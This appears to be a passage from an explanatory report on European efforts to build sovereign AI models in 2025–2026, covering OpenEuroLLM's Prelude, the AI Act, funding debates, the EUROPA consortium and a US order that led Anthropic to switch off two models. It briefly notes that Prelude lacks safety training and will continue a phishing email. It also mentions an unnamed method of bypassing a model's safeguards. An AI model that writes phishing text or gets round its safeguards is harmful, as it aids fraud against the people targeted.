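The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Prelude's training took an estimated 5.5 × 10²³, about an eighteenth of that, so the rules on testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents don't apply to it. The 32B model, if trained on the same amount of text, would reach a fifth of the threshold.

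The consortium must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' opt-outs from text mining. KIberblick reports that the summary accompanies the model card. In 2025 Oepen, Bañón and colleagues pledged that the final choice of data would follow copyright and privacy law. Their catalogue accepted only datasets that were publicly accessible, had clear terms and did not forbid AI training. These conditions apply to each dataset as a whole, but a dataset's compiler might not own the rights to the millions of pages in it. The main data is public, so a newspaper can at least search it for its own articles.

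None of this required the consortium to make the model safe to talk to, and Prelude has so far had no safety training. It does not refuse requests, so if someone types the opening of a phishing email, it will try to write the rest. OpenEuroLLM advises against using it for high-stakes decisions, or as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. For now, that work is left to whoever adapts the model. The weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a single large graphics card, and by 4 December other people had posted their own versions on Hugging Face.

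## The dispute over sovereign European models, 2025 to 2026

People had been arguing about OpenEuroLLM for almost two years when Prelude 9B came out. Supporters want "sovereign" models, which Europeans can build, inspect, run and change without depending on a foreign supplier, though they differ on how much of this they require. The argument mixes three questions: whether Europe needs its own foundation models, whether public money should pay for them, and whether a large consortium can build them. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Anastasia Stasenko, an early critic, praised European companies that build models but doubted that a consortium of 20 could do it well.

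### The reception of OpenEuroLLM

In February 2025 TechCrunch called OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million budget "a drop in the ocean" compared with the spending of the largest AI companies, in an article that Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* reposts. Meta, one of those companies, will invest $125 billion in 2026, according to Afek Shamir's commentary in AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). At that rate, Meta invests the equivalent of OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget about every three hours.

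Peter Sarlin, the project's co-lead, replied that the money was mostly for people, because EuroHPC would provide the computing. He also said that the project did not have to build a product like ChatGPT, and that a model alone doesn't cost billions. Prelude's training cost partly supports his argument. At an assumed rental price of €2 per GPU hour, its estimated 1.2 million hours of training would cost €2.4 million. But Prelude is small, and larger models cost far more.

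Stasenko, a co-founder of the model developer Pleias, questioned whether "sprawling consortia of 20+ organizations" could be as focused as a small firm. She cited Mistral and LightOn as focused teams that bear the consequences of their own choices. LightOn is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM, so her objection applies to how the partners work together rather than to their ability. Jan Hajič, who coordinates OpenEuroLLM, answered that it was not starting from zero, because most of HPLT's partners outside Britain had joined it. He also hoped that combining academic expertise with companies' focus could produce something new. Sarlin told The Next Web (2025) that the consortium would replace "many small, fragmented projects" with a single effort.

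OpenEuroLLM had much the same aim as EuroLLM, whose nine partners had released two models in late 2024, but did not replace it. André Martins, head of research at EuroLLM partner Unbabel, complained about the similar name and asked the two groups not to repeat work already done. Hajič called the situation unfortunate and said that EU funding rules restricted work with organisations outside the EU, such as EuroLLM's partner in Edinburgh. The two projects later cooperated on synthetic text for small languages.

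### Whether Europe needs its own models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because a nationality rule was hard to apply on a shared cloud service. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

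Politicians from several parties called for home-grown AI. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) reports, among other reactions, that Jordan Bardella of France's far-right National Rally wanted more support for Mistral and that Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, wanted more investment. The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory", according to the headline of Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

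Researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own, because the United States can shut off American models at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

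A contract with Anthropic would not have been enough in June, because the order came from the US government. Röttger's plan therefore depends on the trade threats, which work only if Washington cares more about the trade than about whatever it is trying to protect. Shamir suggests that Europe could also gain leverage from data centres, because AI companies are short of computing power and a company that relied on European sites would have more to lose from a ban. But Europe has little computing power to offer yet. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen adds that Europe lacks large data centres and the power generation to run them. This shortage is as much a problem for bargaining for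 access as for building models.

Europe also had substitutes for the missing models. A week after the order, Shamir judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5 and open models only months behind. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes them as a supply that US export controls cannot reach. A Dutch hospital running a downloaded Chinese model on its own server would have been unaffected on 12 June.

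The shutdown is therefore a strong argument for keeping a capable model on European computers, but a weaker one for training it in Europe. The case for training depends on whether foreign companies will keep publishing their models' weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks nobody should count on this, and wants several European providers. In the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*, EuroLLM's developers also cite "uncertain availability" as a reason for their work.

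Shamir favours both building models and bargaining for access. He accepts that most European businesses can manage without the best model for now, but expects Europe to need it eventually, especially to find security holes before attackers do. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that Europe was better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cybersecurity risks. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad (2026) take a position closer to Shamir's in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, arguing that the choices Europe has later will depend on the capacities it builds now.

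### Whether public money should pay for them

Shamir doubts that subsidies alone could ever match American spending. In Euronext's *France's OVHcloud plans frontier AI models*, Octave Klaba, founder of the French cloud company OVHcloud, estimates that a project that might once have cost €1 billion could now be attempted for €150–200 million, thanks to better chips, training techniques and synthetic data. That is still seven to ten times the EU's contribution to OpenEuroLLM.

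SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, objects to copying existing models. Jano Costard, its head of challenges, says that "if we simply copy what the leading labs did five years ago," Europe will end up five years behind. The agency is running a €125 million competition for new approaches. When SPRIND (2026) opened applications in May, it excluded incremental improvements to existing designs and required applicants to aim for at least a tenfold improvement on one important measure, such as energy use or the amount of data needed.

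In July SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams, each getting up to €3 million for the first stage. A jury will then choose up to six to receive another €8 million each, and later up to three to receive a further €15.5 million each. SPRIND takes no shares in return. A team that gets through all three stages will have received up to €26.5 million by autumn 2028, and SPRIND will then help it raise €1 billion from public and private investors. Stopping the weaker projects early saves money, and this is hard to do with a three-year grant to a fixed consortium. The competition is also open to British and Swiss teams, who make up four of the ten.

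SPRIND's competition and OpenEuroLLM have different goals. Several teams in SPRIND's competition work on robots, industrial measurements or automated science, which will not give Latvian schools a better language model soon. The market may not provide one either, because there are few Latvian customers. AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London have each raised more than $1 billion from private investors, so European AI companies can raise money without a grant, but they have less reason to spend it on collecting and publishing text in small languages. That is the best argument for public funding of OpenEuroLLM, and it holds even if the project's models never catch up with the leading ones.

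Governments can also support a single company. In November 2026 OVHcloud unveiled Olala mini 7A1B, its first model, which it trained from scratch with public help. Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM* values that help at €7 million in computing hours on three public supercomputers. The model's name suggests that it has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Some of OVHcloud's expertise came from Dragon LLM, a French start-up it had agreed to buy in March. According to OVHcloud (2026), Dragon LLM was one of the winners of an earlier European Commission competition.

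### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition for a much larger model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) asks for an open, general-purpose model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, which should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The single winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project, runs the competition. The announcement does not name the EU programme that funds AI-BOOST, so it gives no basis for counting the competition as DIGITAL spending.

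The Commission suggests a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to train a large model. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 30 billion parameters per token, takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, only five times as many as Prelude's training. If the model used all 500 billion for each token, its training would take almost 17 times as many operations. The design does not reduce memory use, because the computer still has to hold every parameter. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes, compared with Prelude's 18. A town council could run Prelude on one graphics card but would probably have to rent a server for the larger model.

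On 19 June, a week after the US order, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission promises an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the model would show that Europe "can match the best". Trabucchi gives a more practical reason in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*: the EU could apply the AI Act and privacy law to a model trained and run in Europe without negotiating with foreign companies.

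EUROPA had not released a model by the end of October. The Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) gives the planned size as about 500 billion parameters and the expected release as 2027, and names two of Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes as members. On 20 October Domyn released its own 4-billion-parameter model, Domyn Edge, which it had trained on the Leonardo supercomputer.

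Domyn has experience with larger models. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two, with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. The company raised about $1.1 billion in August to expand its own supercomputer, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that roughly 90% of this was debt. Domyn needs paying customers to repay it. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says the two main obstacles are a lack of investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to adopt European systems.

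### Whether a large consortium can build them

OpenEuroLLM has shown that 20 partners can produce a competitive small model, although it was four months late. But Hajič's account gives some support to Stasenko's objection. In a March 2026 statement (OpenEuroLLM, 2026), he said that creating a model "within a large consortium" was challenging and gave particular credit to the core partners, which suggests that a smaller group did much of the work.

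OVHcloud's model is a poor comparison for OpenEuroLLM, because the company bought a team that was already building models. EuroLLM is a closer match, since it also relies on public supercomputers and covers the same official languages. EuroLLM's nine partners have built a 22-billion-parameter model, while OpenEuroLLM has just begun work on its 32-billion-parameter model. But EuroLLM started earlier, so its lead may have little to do with the size of its consortium.

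A consortium also cannot make the strongest companies join. Hajič approached Mistral, France's best-known model developer, before the launch, but this did not lead to a focused discussion. The Commission put a company in charge of EUROPA, which may help with focus. It will be hard to judge whether that works better than having a university in charge before EUROPA's model comes out.

### Performance in smaller European languages

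So far, Prelude has no clear lead in the languages that American and Chinese companies neglect, where a European developer might be expected to do best. In the consortium's own multilingual tests, its average is about the same as that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, and it is behind in German. Similar averages can also hide large differences in individual languages, so Prelude might, for example, be better in Latvian and worse in Spanish.

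Foreign models can do well in small languages because, as Rehm and colleagues explained in 2025, a model applies some of what it learns in English to other languages. Prelude's training data includes more text in those small languages, and its tokenizer was built for them, but Alibaba may have trained its model on far more text overall. A Latvian ministry choosing between the two would learn more by testing both on a few hundred of its own letters and having Latvian staff mark the answers than by comparing the developers' average scores.

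### Foreign chips, designs and owners

Hajič hoped in 2025 that even a model that was only good would have "all the components based in Europe". Prelude has an architecture modelled on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and was trained on chips from Nvidia, an American company. AMD, also American, owns the company that co-led the project at its launch.

The Qwen design matters least. Alibaba published it and the consortium trained its own parameters, so Alibaba cannot withdraw or change Prelude. AMD could take its staff off the project, which might delay the next model, but the other partners would still have the data, code and weights.

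Europe's main dependence is on chips, whose sale the United States can restrict. Prelude will keep running on the computers that Europeans already own, but each larger model needs more chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given much of eastern Europe less access to advanced chips than western Europe. EuroHPC's next machine for AI, LUMI-AI, will reduce this dependence only slightly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that the French state-owned company Bull will build the machine with European cooling and connections between processors, but with chips from AMD. Domyn also depends on foreign partners, and is building its supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026).

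How much this matters depends on what sovereignty requires. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines it as the ability to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. Prelude meets that standard, but a ten-year European effort to keep up with the leading models would not, because it would need new American chips throughout.

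### What full openness adds to downloadable weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it offline and fine-tune it, whether it was developed in Europe or China. With a fully open model, people can also search the training data for the cause of a mistake and build a successor. Most of Prelude's training data can be searched this way.

Being able to build a successor protects against the risk Hein describes. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, existing copies of Qwen would still work but would gradually go out of date. By contrast, another group could replace OpenEuroLLM's models if the project shut down, by adding newer text to its published data and training again. The group would need a supercomputer for several weeks and would have to replace the data for the final training phase if the consortium had not yet published it.

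A developer that publishes all its training data cannot use text that it has no right to redistribute. Hajič expected in 2025 that OpenEuroLLM might have to withhold some of its data for this reason and show it only to auditors. American and Chinese companies can also use the published data, so openness does not give Europe an exclusive advantage. EUROPA may keep its training data private. The Commission has promised an "open-source" model, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, does not require developers of open-source AI to release their training data.

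### The distance from the leading models in December 2026

Europe's publicly funded models are far behind the best American ones. Prelude performs close to other small open models, but it cannot yet reliably follow instructions. Before the June order, Anthropic had shared Mythos with a small group of American organisations, which used it to strengthen their cyber defences. Private European developers have not closed the gap either. Geiping said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years.

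Greater size and spending may not be enough to catch up. Shamir points out that Meta's models still do not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic despite its $125 billion. EUROPA's model will also have to compete with whatever the leaders have released by 2027.

European governments have responded with a larger plan, the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission announced on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is over 20 times what the EU is paying towards the language alliance's four projects.
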